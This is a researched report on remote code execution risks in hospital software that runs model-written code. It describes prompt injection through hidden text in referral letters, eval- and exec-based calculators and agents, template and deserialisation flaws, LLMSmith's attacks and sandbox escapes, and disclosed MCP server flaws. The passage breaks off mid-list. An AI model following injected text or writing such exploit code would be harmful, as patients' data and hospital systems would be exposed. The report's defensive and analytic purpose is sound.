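# Remote code execution in clinical software that uses language models

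## How clinical software comes to run code chosen by a language model

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker's code runs on a computer the attacker can reach only through a network or through content sent to it. RCE is serious because the code can usually do whatever its host program may do. Cloudflare's introductory page *What is remote code execution?* lists installing more malware and stealing sensitive data among its uses. Attackers have generally got in through flaws in web applications and network infrastructure. Software built around large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, has added another route. Some of this software runs text produced by the model as code, and hospitals have begun to use such software on patient data.

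### From text to action

A language model only produces text. It receives a sequence of words called the prompt. It then calculates which fragment of text, or token, is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. It cannot open a file or send a message itself. Its output affects a hospital's systems only when an ordinary program around the model reads that output and acts on it.

A clinical program can act on a user's question by asking a language model for code. It forwards the question with a request for a short Python script, then passes the reply to an interpreter, the software that runs Python code. An execution point is a place in a program where a string runs as code or goes to the operating system as a command. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security last revised in January 2025, warns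 that someone who can steer what the model writes can make such an application run harmful code. The consequences it lists include stolen data, outages and escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what running code can reach.

The program can also offer the model tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database query, a file write or a shell command (a direct command to the operating system). The developer describes the tools in the prompt. To call one, the model replies with structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The program reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, where it shapes the model's next output. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of these calls towards a goal. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*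 (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines agent systems similarly, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. Developers often take the scaffolding from a framework (a library or platform for building applications around a language model), such as LangChain. Some also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an application find and call tools offered by separate server programs.

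Tools differ greatly in how much they leave to the model. A function that fetches a patient's latest potassium result runs the same few lines every time, and the model supplies only the patient number. A shell tool runs any command the model writes. Database queries fall between the two. SQL, the language of most clinical databases, mainly reads and changes tables. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a hostile query can sometimes go as far as running code as the database server. A fixed function can also accidentally let the model run code if the function's author pastes an argument from the model into a command without checking it.

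### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

The model receives the hospital's standing instructions, a doctor's question and the text of a patient's record in one prompt. Older kinds of software have reliable ways to keep instructions separate from data. With a parameterised SQL query, for example, the developer fixes the query first and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token, whether the earlier tokens came from the hospital or from a stranger.

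Developers tag the parts of a prompt to mark whether text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and the tags are supposed to determine whose text has authority. To test how well the tags work, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which tag enclosed a passage. They found that models internally represented text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request, even when its tag marked it as outside content.

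Researchers disagree about how permanent the problem is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures, which represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space. Even if the proof holds, it does not estimate how often attacks succeed or cover architectures that enforce a separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. It adds that separation would not be enough, because a false value in a document can become the argument of a tool call without the model following any instruction. David C thinks operators can reduce the risk but probably never remove it, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system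 that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

For a hospital these positions come to nearly the same thing. Whoever designs the system should assume that hostile text will sometimes work.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as instructions even though the operator meant it as data. For example, a hospital's AI assistant that reads a general practitioner's two-page referral letter to draft a summary for the consultant might treat text in the letter as instructions.

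In a direct injection, the person using the assistant, either a member of staff or someone with a stolen password, tells it to ignore its rules. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who does this and then asks for a list of all patients with an HIV diagnosis.

In an indirect injection, the letter itself contains a sentence addressed to the assistant. When the consultant asks for the summary, that sentence enters the prompt with the rest of the letter. Its writer doesn't need an account at the hospital, and the consultant may never notice it. Alt and colleagues mention hiding text by making it white on a white background, or by using characters that software processes but does not display. Goh and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in documentation systems connected to patient records,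 where the injection could be in an imported note or any outside document.

Both kinds of injection change only what the model writes. Whether any code runs depends on the program that receives the output.

### What counts as remote code execution

If the hidden sentence in the letter works, the summary might leave out a penicillin allergy. That would be a dangerous medical error, but none of the attacker's code would have run.

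*Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), a GP's commentary on healthcare agents, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could have led the assistant to send a user's private data to the email's author without the user clicking anything. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. EchoLeak would have been serious in a GP practice, but it is data leakage rather than remote code execution, because it used only the software's existing functions.

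A third possibility is that an authorised tool call is misused. If the assistant is allowed to edit medication lists, the sentence might get it to edit one. Goh and colleagues discuss this as excessive agency, which means that a model has more permissions than its task needs. Here too, the hospital's own code runs, and the attacker influences only when it runs and with what values.

A sentence in a letter leads to remote code execution (RCE) when it gets the assistant's model to write code of the letter writer's choosing, and the program runs that code in an interpreter or a shell. Because the hospital authorised the interpreter, it can be unclear whether a case counts as RCE. A workable test is whether the attacker determined the code or only its arguments. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to applications that use language models, draws a similar distinction between two kinds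 of target: applications that can run commands on their host and applications that can read sensitive databases.

RCE differs from these other outcomes because code with enough access can cause all of them, and some that the hospital never built a tool for. RCE is not automatically the worst outcome, though, since a changed insulin dose could hurt someone sooner than code confined to an empty sandbox.

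An attacker may also be able to run code without manipulating the model, because the servers behind these applications can have ordinary flaws, such as a faulty password check. NIST separates these flaws from the risks that come from the model. Public vulnerability records include both kinds. A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability, and CVSS is the standard score for severity, from 0 to 10. A published score normally describes the flaw in general, so a hospital still has to work out how serious the flaw is in its own installation.

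### Where the software sits in care

Most of this software works with or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital system that holds patients' notes, results, orders and prescriptions. Programs often exchange data with it through FHIR, the standard format and web interface for health record systems.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was ambient documentation, in which software turns a recording of a consultation into a clinical note (73%). Hospitals also used AI to suggest billing codes from the chart (45%), draft messages for patient portals (42%) and write discharge summaries (34%). About 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, but this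 counts as predictive AI in the survey, and much of it may not involve a language model.

None of these figures measures exposure to RCE. The survey asked what hospitals use AI for, and a tool that drafts portal messages may have no execution point. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had models from third parties and 61% from their EHR developer, so in many cases a vendor would have to provide the details of what runs and where.

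Record search goes further than drafting because the software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind in the EHR of a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes.

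Analytics is the most natural use for model-written code in clinical software. Hospital managers need patient counts and equipment reports, and according to *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, they often wait for an analyst to write the SQL or script. A model can write it instead. *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses in liver diseases* describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco, that turns plain-language questions into executable database queries inside the university's secure AI platform. *EC2Seq2Sql* does something similar to match patients with clinical trials, using LangChain and GPT-4, which makes a general-purpose framework part of a clinical tool. *An LLM-assisted framework for accelerated and verifiable clinical hypothesis testing* (Gim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more conservative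 design, which uses the model to interpret a research question, leaves execution to deterministic pipelines and keeps patient-level data away from the steps that involve the model.

Full agents were still rare in hospitals in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reports on research by the firm KLAS in which 17 of more than 3,000 respondents mentioned agentic AI and only one organisation said it was using the technology. That count is at least nine months old, and the market is changing quickly. Armitage describes the ambition, which is for agents to process incoming letters, arrange investigations and book follow-up appointments.

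### Three questions for any system

To assess a system's exposure, it helps to know who can put text or requests into it, what executes, and with which permissions. Labels such as "assistant" or "copilot" are little help.

People who aren't users of the software can also put text into it. For example, a patient can write through the portal, or an outside practice can send a letter. Anyone who can reach the server over the network may also be able to send it commands directly, without going through the model.

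Answering the second question requires tracing the model's output to the point where a program acts on it. The output may become text on a screen, an argument to a fixed function, a database query or a script. Code can also run elsewhere in the application, for instance in a tool server that the hospital installed and forgot about.

The third concerns the account under which the code runs, and which files, databases and network addresses that account can reach. The old rule is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. David C relays a stricter version for language models, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. For example, an assistant reading a letter from a stranger would have only the access that the stranger has. Few of these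 ideas are new. Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, according to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

The risk depends on all the answers together. If a summariser's output never reaches an execution point, a hostile letter can still mislead a doctor but cannot run code. An interpreter that only two analysts can reach, and that works on made-up data, is a modest risk even if it has broad permissions on its own machine.

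### A cohort assistant

Suppose a hospital has built a cohort assistant from ordinary parts to answer questions about groups of patients. Staff sign in to a chat page on the hospital network. An application server behind the page runs the framework and has a Python interpreter on the same machine. The server sends prompts to a language model over a network connection. It can also access a folder of uploaded letters and a reporting database that receives a copy of EHR data through FHIR every night. The server does all its work under one service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

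A typical question goes through the system like this:

1. A diabetes nurse asks how many patients over 60 with type 2 diabetes have had no eye examination in the past year.
2. The server assembles a prompt from the hospital's standing instructions, a description of the database tables and her question.
3. The model returns a short Python script.
4. The server passes the script to the interpreter, which runs it under the service account and queries the reporting database.
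5. The server puts the result into a new prompt, and the model turns the numbers into a readable answer. If the script failed, the server sends back the error message and asks for a corrected script.

Staff can also upload a referral letter and ask how similar patients have fared. The server then extracts the letter's text and adds it to the prompt in step 2, next to the instructions and the question. The letters come from GP practices and other hospitals, and occasionally from patients who bring their own scanned copy. The nurse sees the finished answer, but sees the script only if she opens a panel underneath it.

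## What analysis of source code and security advisories shows

The cohort assistant's source code clearly shows where the program passes the model's script to an interpreter, but execution points in other programs are harder to find. Researchers have looked for them by tracing paths through source code and by sorting published security advisories. Almost all of this work covers general-purpose open-source software, because outsiders can read its code, so how the findings apply to clinical products has to be inferred.

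### From a sum to a command

Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so developers often give them a calculator. In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024) traced how text becomes running code in the calculator of LoLLMs, an open-source program that gives users one interface to many language models.

A hospital tool with the same design could work out a patient's body mass index. If a nurse asks for the index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, the request goes through these steps:

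1. The program puts its standing instructions in front of her question. They list a function called "calculate", explain that it takes a mathematical expression as text, and give the format for calling it.
2. The model replies with a short block of structured text that names the function and supplies the expression 70 / 1.75**2.
3. The program searches the reply for blocks in that format and extracts the function's name and the expression.
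4. It finds the name in its list of functions and runs the matching one.
5. The function passes the expression to eval, Python's evaluation function, which returns 22.9.
6. The program gives the number back to the model, which puts it in a sentence for the nurse.

Code execution happens in step 5, through Python's eval function. This function evaluates any Python expression, not just arithmetic, and some expressions can send commands to the operating system. A calculator needs only numbers, operators and a few mathematical functions, so a small parser that accepts nothing else would do the same job more safely.

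The LoLLMs developers had foreseen part of the problem and switched off Python's built-in functions, allowing only names from its mathematics library. Reiner got around this with one of several known tricks for defeating restrictions set within Python. The model twice failed to make the function call, but complied when Reiner presented the task as help with formatting. This worked because the program treated almost any block of structured text in the reply as a function call, even one without the proper label (step 3). The model could therefore trigger the calculator while appearing only to show the user an example. The developers have since fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-6982).

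Reiner typed the request as an ordinary user and didn't test whether a document could deliver it. In principle, a referral letter could do so if the model copied an expression from the letter into a call.

Other programs besides LoLLMs have had dangerous calculators. Ma, Rong and colleagues list an earlier case in LangChain's mathematics component (*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and Liu, Deng and colleagues found another in the Griptape framework (*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, 2024). Clinical work involves many small formulas, such as those for kidney function or drug doses, so a developer of clinical software could easily build a similar calculator.

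### Other kinds of execution point

Many frameworks run code from the model on purpose. LangChain, for example, has a ready-made agent that answers questions about tables of data. Like the cohort assistant, it runs Python code that the model writes for each question, in this case through exec, a Python function that runs whole scripts. Running this code is the intended feature, so there is no coding error to fix. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reported it as a vulnerability, and it has a CVE with a CVSS score of 9.8. Developers who need this feature can still make their application safer by changing where the code runs and what it can reach.

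A program can also run the model's code by accident while reading a tool call. The program has to convert an argument such as "[4.1, 5.2]" from text into a list of numbers. An evaluation function does this quickly, but it also runs any code in the argument. A 2025 advisory (GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw, also CVE-2025-9141) describes a flaw of this type in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models on their own servers. A hospital could be exposed even if it gives the model no tool riskier than a lookup of potassium results, because the parser reads the argument before the lookup runs. The attacker's code would run on the server that hosts the model, which several applications may share.

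A flaw in the framework LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911) was that the software passed SQL written by the model straight to SQLite, a small database engine. SQLite can attach another database file and creates the file if it doesn't exist, so a hostile query could create files on the server. Creating a file doesn't itself run code, but it can lead to code execution if another program later runs the file. Software that turns questions into SQL may also contain an interpreter that its buyers don't expect. Liu and colleagues found that the main question-answering function of Vanna, which Reiner describes as an SQL agent, ran code from the model without checking it.

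Template engines can also allow remote code execution. A template engine fills values into a standard letter or web page and evaluates any expressions it finds between special markers. This is fairly safe if the developer writes the template and the model's text is inserted as a value, but dangerous if the program treats the model's text as the template. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a documented case in which an application made this mistake with Jinja2, a common Python template engine. An injected prompt could get the model to write template code that made the engine run an operating system command. In a hospital, software that produces discharge letters is a sensible place to check for this flaw.

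Deserialisation, which means rebuilding a program's objects from stored or transmitted data, can also run code. Pickle, Python's usual format for this, can contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. Advisories about language model software often mention deserialisation, but many of these attacks don't involve anything the model writes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, counted 28 flaws in which software loaded a model file unsafely. The attacker gets someone to load a doctored file, and the code runs before the model produces any text. A model's configuration files can also carry a hostile template, as in a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different models. Wang and colleagues also describe a flaw in Ray, a system for distributed computing, that lets an attacker send the harmful object over the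 network.

Filtering incoming letters does not protect a hospital from a model file that has been tampered with. To defend against that, the hospital has to control where its model files come from and prefer formats that hold only data.

### LLMSmith

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic search for these flaws that they knew of. They built a tool called LLMSmith and applied it to 11 frameworks written in Python, among them LangChain, LlamaIndex and Auto-GPT. They presented the results at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2024. (Earlier drafts give other counts.)

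The first part of LLMSmith is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The tool starts at functions that can run code or commands, such as exec and eval, and works backwards. It searches the framework for files that mention one of these functions and finds the code that calls it, then the code that calls that, until it reaches a function intended for application developers. The resulting list of calls is a call chain. In LangChain, one chain runs from the function that creates the data-table agent, through the agent and its Python tool, to exec.

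Because LLMSmith reads only the files it needs, it analyzed all 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, an existing analysis tool, had produced no result for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. The trade-off is that LLMSmith doesn't follow data through the program. Its call chains show that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text can reach the last one. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the 51 chains by hand and found that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. In some of the others, the attacker couldn't control what reached the dangerous function. Auto-GPT's chains failed because it ran the code in a separate container, though other researchers had already found a way out of that container.

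The analysis and checks found 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed RCE and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Ten of the 11 frameworks, all but Auto-GPT, had at least one. Developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities, and the work led to 13 CVEs. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. The other three, in LangChain and Langflow, required a malicious file or a direct request to the server.

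A flaw in a framework matters only if applications expose it, so the second part of LLMSmith tests live applications. The researchers collected 51 public ones. They had the source code for 24, all of which called one of six functions the researchers already knew to be vulnerable. They found the other 27 through app directories and social networks, and the code for these was mostly not public.

When an application is tested through its chat box, the model can produce made-up output for code it never ran. LLMSmith therefore began with tasks whose answers a model could hardly produce correctly without running code, such as calculating the hash of a random string (a long number derived from the string by a fixed procedure). An application had to get at least two of three such tasks right. The tool then tried harmless system commands, such as listing a folder. If that failed, it tried prompts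 designed to bypass the model's restrictions and code designed to bypass the framework's restrictions. The last tests checked whether the server could contact an outside machine, and whether it would download and run a script that gave the testers control.

The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, 16 by RCE and one by SQL injection. Seven of the 16 needed no special technique. The researchers could take full control of the application's host on 14 servers, and on four of these they could also obtain administrator rights.

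Liu and colleagues looked for applications likely to have the problem, so their success rate of one in three is weak evidence of how common it was. The 34 failures are more informative. Thirteen of those applications were malfunctioning, ten could not run code, and only two had a recognisable protection, which was to run the code in the user's own browser instead of on the server. Only 20 of the 51 applications passed the test for running code, and 16 of the 51 allowed RCE, so an attack usually worked once an application could run code from the model.

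The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications whose source code the researchers had, and on only 3 of the other 27. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to seeing the code. How the applications were selected probably explains some of it too, since every application in the first group called a vulnerable function and nine in the second couldn't run code. Either way, a failed attack on a closed-source product is weak evidence that the product is safe.

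All of these tests were direct injections by someone typing into a public web page. Outsiders can't normally do that to a hospital application behind a staff login.

Maintainers of eight of the frameworks replied within a day or two, but fixes often took much longer. LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting platform Streamlit added warnings about functions that run code. LlamaIndex also changed the function that Liu and colleagues had attacked, but they then bypassed the change through another library. PandasAI already had its own sandbox when they tested it, and they escaped that too. Some application developers added protections within two hours, but seven reports to developers had received no reply when the paper was published.

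Similar flaws kept appearing. Langroid, one of the 11 frameworks, received a new CVE in 2025 for a different agent (CVE-2025-46725). An attacker could get that agent to put an expression in a query plan, and an evaluation function would then run the expression. Liu and colleagues tested a 2023 version of LangChain, so a hospital can't determine its current exposure from their results. It needs to know which version it runs and which functions its application calls.

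### Counting published flaws

Advisories cover much more software than one team can examine in detail. Three recent studies have classified them, each using its own selection criteria.

Wang and colleagues searched public vulnerability databases, the bug-bounty site huntr and security companies' reports for flaws in 567 popular open-source projects that support language models. They removed duplicates and anything older than late 2022. Two researchers independently labelled the rest by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The final set contained 529 flaws in 77 projects. Huntr supplied 348 of these, so the set partly reflects where bounty hunters could earn money.

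Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, ran a keyword search of security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026, and found 295. They checked the 133 affected software packages and excluded 35 advisories whose packages had little to do with language models. They drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260, and two researchers labelled each sampled advisory with categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of risks.

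Ma and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether an attacker could exploit each flaw without the model. They gathered 2,888 records for 230 open-source components eligible for huntr bounties. Five researchers reconstructed how each attack worked and left doubtful cases out of the group that needs the model. The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, has 116 flaws, 41 of which need the model to be exploited.

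| Study | Flaws classified | Flaws that involve the model | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 (5%) | Programs that used the model's output without proper checks |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 | 18 (18%) | Advisories labelled as prompt injection |
| Ma and colleagues | 116 | 41 (35%) | Flaws that an attacker cannot exploit without the model |

The percentages differ mainly because the studies use different denominators. Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws are 1.4% of the 2,888 records they began with. In an older dataset of 1,229 flaws, they found only 11 that needed the model. Adding the studies' totals together would count some flaws twice, because the studies draw on some of the same databases. For example, one LlamaIndex flaw appears in both the LLMSmith results and Wang and colleagues' set.

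The studies agree more on what happens when the model is involved, and generated code is the largest group in both. Of the 24 flaws that Wang and colleagues attribute to unchecked output, 11 led to the injection of code or commands and five to the injection of database queries. The rest affected files, web pages or network requests. Among the 41 in LiLCVE, 20 involved running code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven involved running generated queries, seven the misuse of an agent's tools, four the unsafe display of the model's output and three errors in parsing it, including the vLLM flaw.

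Wang and colleagues, however, class 431 of the 529 flaws in their set as traditional. The largest group, with 121 flaws, is path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. A hospital that guards only against prompt injection would miss most of the known flaws in the software around its model.

### Old weaknesses, new route

Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness in the advisories they studied. The most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, all much older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian come to a similar view by working out how an attacker might reach each of eight classic web flaws through a model. In their account, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts it, rather than creating the flaw itself.

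That paper catalogues attacks but does not show how common the flaws are. Five of its eight attacks rest on documented cases, including SQL injection, template injection and a command injection through an MCP server. The other three are scenarios the authors constructed by analogy. They left out applications that run model-written code directly because others had covered them. In one documented case, which involved no code execution, a shop's chatbot looked up any order number a visitor typed without checking whose order it was, and disclosed other customers' addresses. A patient portal that accepted patient numbers in the same way would disclose medical records.

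Even if the weaknesses are old, knowing whether the model is involved helps determine who can attack. An advisory for spacy-llm, a library for processing text with language models, correctly classifies the flaw as code injection. But Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisory format has no field to show that the attack passes through prompts and the model's output. A security team that sorts advisories by category therefore can't tell which flaws a sentence in a referral letter might trigger and which need access to the server.

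The model's involvement may also make a flaw harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of automated repair tool and language model on the 116 LiLCVE flaws. A repair counted only if it blocked several versions of the attack and left normal functions working. On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws. One of the better combinations, OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repaired 17 of the 41 flaws that need the model (41%) and 45 of the other 75 (60%).

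The gap is real in these data, but its cause is less certain. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for programming language, severity and other factors together, the gap shrank but stayed in the same direction. The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs without calling a live model, so they measured only the repair of the surrounding program. Newer models may do better.

The reasons the repairs failed are more useful to a hospital than the percentages. For the SQLite flaw described above, one tool wrote a filter that rejected queries containing dangerous words. The filter also blocked harmless queries that used a name such as "attach". The LlamaIndex developers instead used a SQLite feature that refuses the dangerous operation however the query is worded. In another case, a tool cleaned the model's output on one path to the screen but missed a second path. Both repairs failed because they checked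 the text and left the point of execution unchanged. A hospital can ask a vendor whether its product checks the text or blocks dangerous operations at the point of execution.

### How far the counts reach

The number of known flaws doesn't show how many systems are vulnerable. One flaw in a popular framework may affect thousands of servers, while another may affect none because nobody uses the function that contains it. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the number of vulnerable systems using a search engine that indexes machines on the public internet. They found 63,243 active services running software from their list and estimated that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Three products, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services.

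These estimates are based on version numbers. Nobody tested whether the flaws could be exploited on these services, and an operator may have disabled the affected feature or added another protection. The scan also didn't distinguish hospitals from other operators. It would miss a server that only hospital staff can access, although a hostile letter could still reach that server.

The counts also don't measure how easily an attacker can reach a flaw. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 flaws that need the model have a critical severity rating, but the difficulty of an attack depends partly on the model, which the hospital or its vendor may change at any time. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket-selling assistant with a deliberately unsafe tool for fetching web addresses, and tried to misuse it with seven models. The models differed substantially in how readily they complied, though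 the application was the same. Reiner similarly found that the LoLLMs sandbox was easy to escape and that most of the effort went into getting the model to comply.

Closed clinical products are the largest gap in this evidence. The advisory studies sampled open-source projects and could count only published flaws. If a vendor quietly repairs a flaw in its own documentation assistant, the flaw may never appear in a public database. Some open-source medical software, such as the imaging toolkit MONAI, has published flaws, but a hospital can't judge a commercial product from those. The hospital may not know that the product contains LangChain or vLLM, in which case it wouldn't realize that an advisory about either one could apply. To check the product against public advisories, the hospital needs a list of components and versions from the vendor.

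## Disclosed flaws in the connections between models and tools

A complete list of a product's components can still omit tools that its users connect later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic created, lets an application use tools that other people wrote. A hospital might therefore buy an assistant with no execution point of its own and then connect it to a tool server that has one.

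### How an application finds and calls a tool

In MCP, the client is the part of an AI application that deals with tools. A server is any program that offers tools, and it can run on the same laptop as the client. Suppose a ward's assistant has a server for laboratory results, and a nurse asks for a patient's latest potassium:

1. The client starts the server, or contacts one that is already running.
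2. The client asks for the list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes.
3. The application puts these descriptions into the prompt with the nurse's question.
4. The model replies with the name of a tool and a patient number.
5. The client sends the server a message that calls the tool with that number.
6. The server runs its own function, which queries the laboratory system, and returns the result for the model to use in its answer.

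The model never contacts the server directly, and the server usually can't distinguish a model-generated call in step 5 from one an attacker wrote by hand.

Until recently, the client and server also opened each connection with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number to be included in later messages. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) announced a new version on 28 July that removes both, so each request must contain all the details needed to process it. Clients can still use the handshake with older servers, and hospitals will probably encounter both versions for some time.

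### Local and network connections

MCP has two standard ways to carry these messages, called transports. The local one is STDIO, short for standard input and output. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess. Messages travel through the text streams that the operating system gives every program, so the server needs no network address. The client usually reads the launch command, which consists of a program name and its arguments, from a settings file. The specification does not limit what that command may be.

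The network transport is Streamable HTTP, in which the server runs independently, can work with many clients, and receives each message as a web request to a single address. (The project has deprecated an older network transport, HTTP+SSE, but it will keep working for at least a year.) Any machine that can reach the address can send a request, so the server has to restrict whose requests it accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires servers to check a field that shows which website a browser request came from. Without this check, a malicious web page could use DNS rebinding to send requests through a visitor's browser to a server on the visitor's own computer. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers use authentication, such as a login, and that servers meant for local use refuse connections from other machines.

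The protocol's history may explain why these protections are optional. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, with a server on the same machine. A login matters less when the only possible caller is the program that started the server.

When a hospital moves a faulty tool from a network transport to STDIO, the move changes who can reach the tool but does not fix the fault. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives messages the same meaning on both transports, so the tool does the same thing on either one.

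### A shell command inside a tool

Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* describes the cause of CVE-2025-53967, a flaw in the Framelink Figma MCP Server. The server gives coding assistants access to designs in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. It has no connection with health care, but any tool that fetches data from a web address could have the same flaw.

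The server first tries to fetch a design with an ordinary web request. If that fails, it uses curl, a command-line program that also makes web requests. The vulnerable versions inserted the web address and other values into a curl command and passed it to the operating system's shell as one line of text. Some characters have a special meaning to a shell, so a crafted address could use them to add a second command, which would run with the server's permissions.

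Programmers can avoid this by starting curl directly and passing it the address as a separate argument. No shell then interprets the address, so this protects much as a parameterised SQL query does. Imperva lists corporate proxies as a common reason for the first request to fail. Hospital networks often have them, so a fallback that rarely runs on a developer's laptop could run every day in a hospital.

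An attacker on the same network could reach the flaw by sending the server a request, because the server accepted connections from other machines by default. Its users might have assumed that only their own computer could reach it. The server issued session numbers, but it gave one to anybody who asked. A malicious website could also reach the server through DNS rebinding. Using STDIO closes these routes, but Imperva points out that hostile text could still cause the model to put the crafted address into a tool call. Imperva presents this as a possibility, not as an attack its researchers carried out.

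Exploiting this flaw doesn't require the model, by the test that Ma and colleagues applied to published flaws, because an attacker can send a request directly to the server. But at a hospital that used the server only through STDIO, the model would be the main route of attack. The appropriate defense against the same CVE can therefore be a firewall rule at one site and distrust of incoming documents at another.

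Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025. Two weeks later, a public proposal for a code change revealed the details of the flaw. The maintainers released a partial fix in August and the complete one, version 0.6.3, on 29 September, almost ten weeks after the details became public.

### A tool server without a login

Ruflo is an open-source platform for running groups of coding agents. In June 2026 the security company Noma reported a flaw in it (CVE-2026-59726) with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The Hacker News reported that Ruflo's default configuration made 233 tools available over the network without a login, including one that ran shell commands.

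The flaw was that anyone who could reach the server could call the shell tool with a single web request. The tool itself had no coding error and worked as its developers intended. The attack did not involve a model, so neither a filter for hostile prompts nor a more careful model would have stopped it.

The score applies to the default configuration, and a firewall could have kept outsiders away from a particular installation. But a firewall at the edge of a hospital network does not stop attacks from an infected office computer inside it.

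Ruflo's tool server ran in a container, a package that separates a program from the rest of the machine. The attacker's shell opened inside the container, but it could still reach the keys for Ruflo's paid access to language models, the users' stored conversations, and the memory that agents consult when they answer. In a clinical assistant, the conversations would contain patients' details, and a false entry in the memory could distort answers to other staff long after the break-in.

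Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, published a fix within 24 hours of the report. From version 3.16.3, the tool server accepts connections only from its own machine by default and restricts the shell tool, and the conversation database requires a login. Updating doesn't undo an earlier attack, so Noma recommends that operators of exposed systems also replace their keys, check the memory for tampering and rebuild the containers.

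A server can conform to the MCP specification without having a login. The July 2026 version strengthens the login procedure, for example by making clients check which login service sent a reply, but this does not protect a server that has no login. Another change may help more: network requests now carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway (a checkpoint between clients and servers) can read it easily. A hospital could use a gateway to block a shell tool for everyone. The server must also compare the header with the body of the request and reject a mismatch. Otherwise an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and the shell tool in the body.

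### Start-up settings that outsiders can change

With STDIO, whoever sets the launch command controls what runs on the client's machine. This is harmless as long as the command comes from the machine's owner. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported several products in which someone else could supply the command.

The company's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users add their own STDIO server by typing a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, when the researchers entered an ordinary operating system command instead, the application reported that the MCP server had failed to start, but the command had already run. They traced the code through a LangChain adapter to Anthropic's official software kit for MCP, which passed the command to the operating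 system without checking it.

OX Security then found several ways for an outsider to supply the command:

- LangFlow, a platform for building AI applications, let any visitor obtain a session token and submit server settings without logging in. The researchers counted more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.
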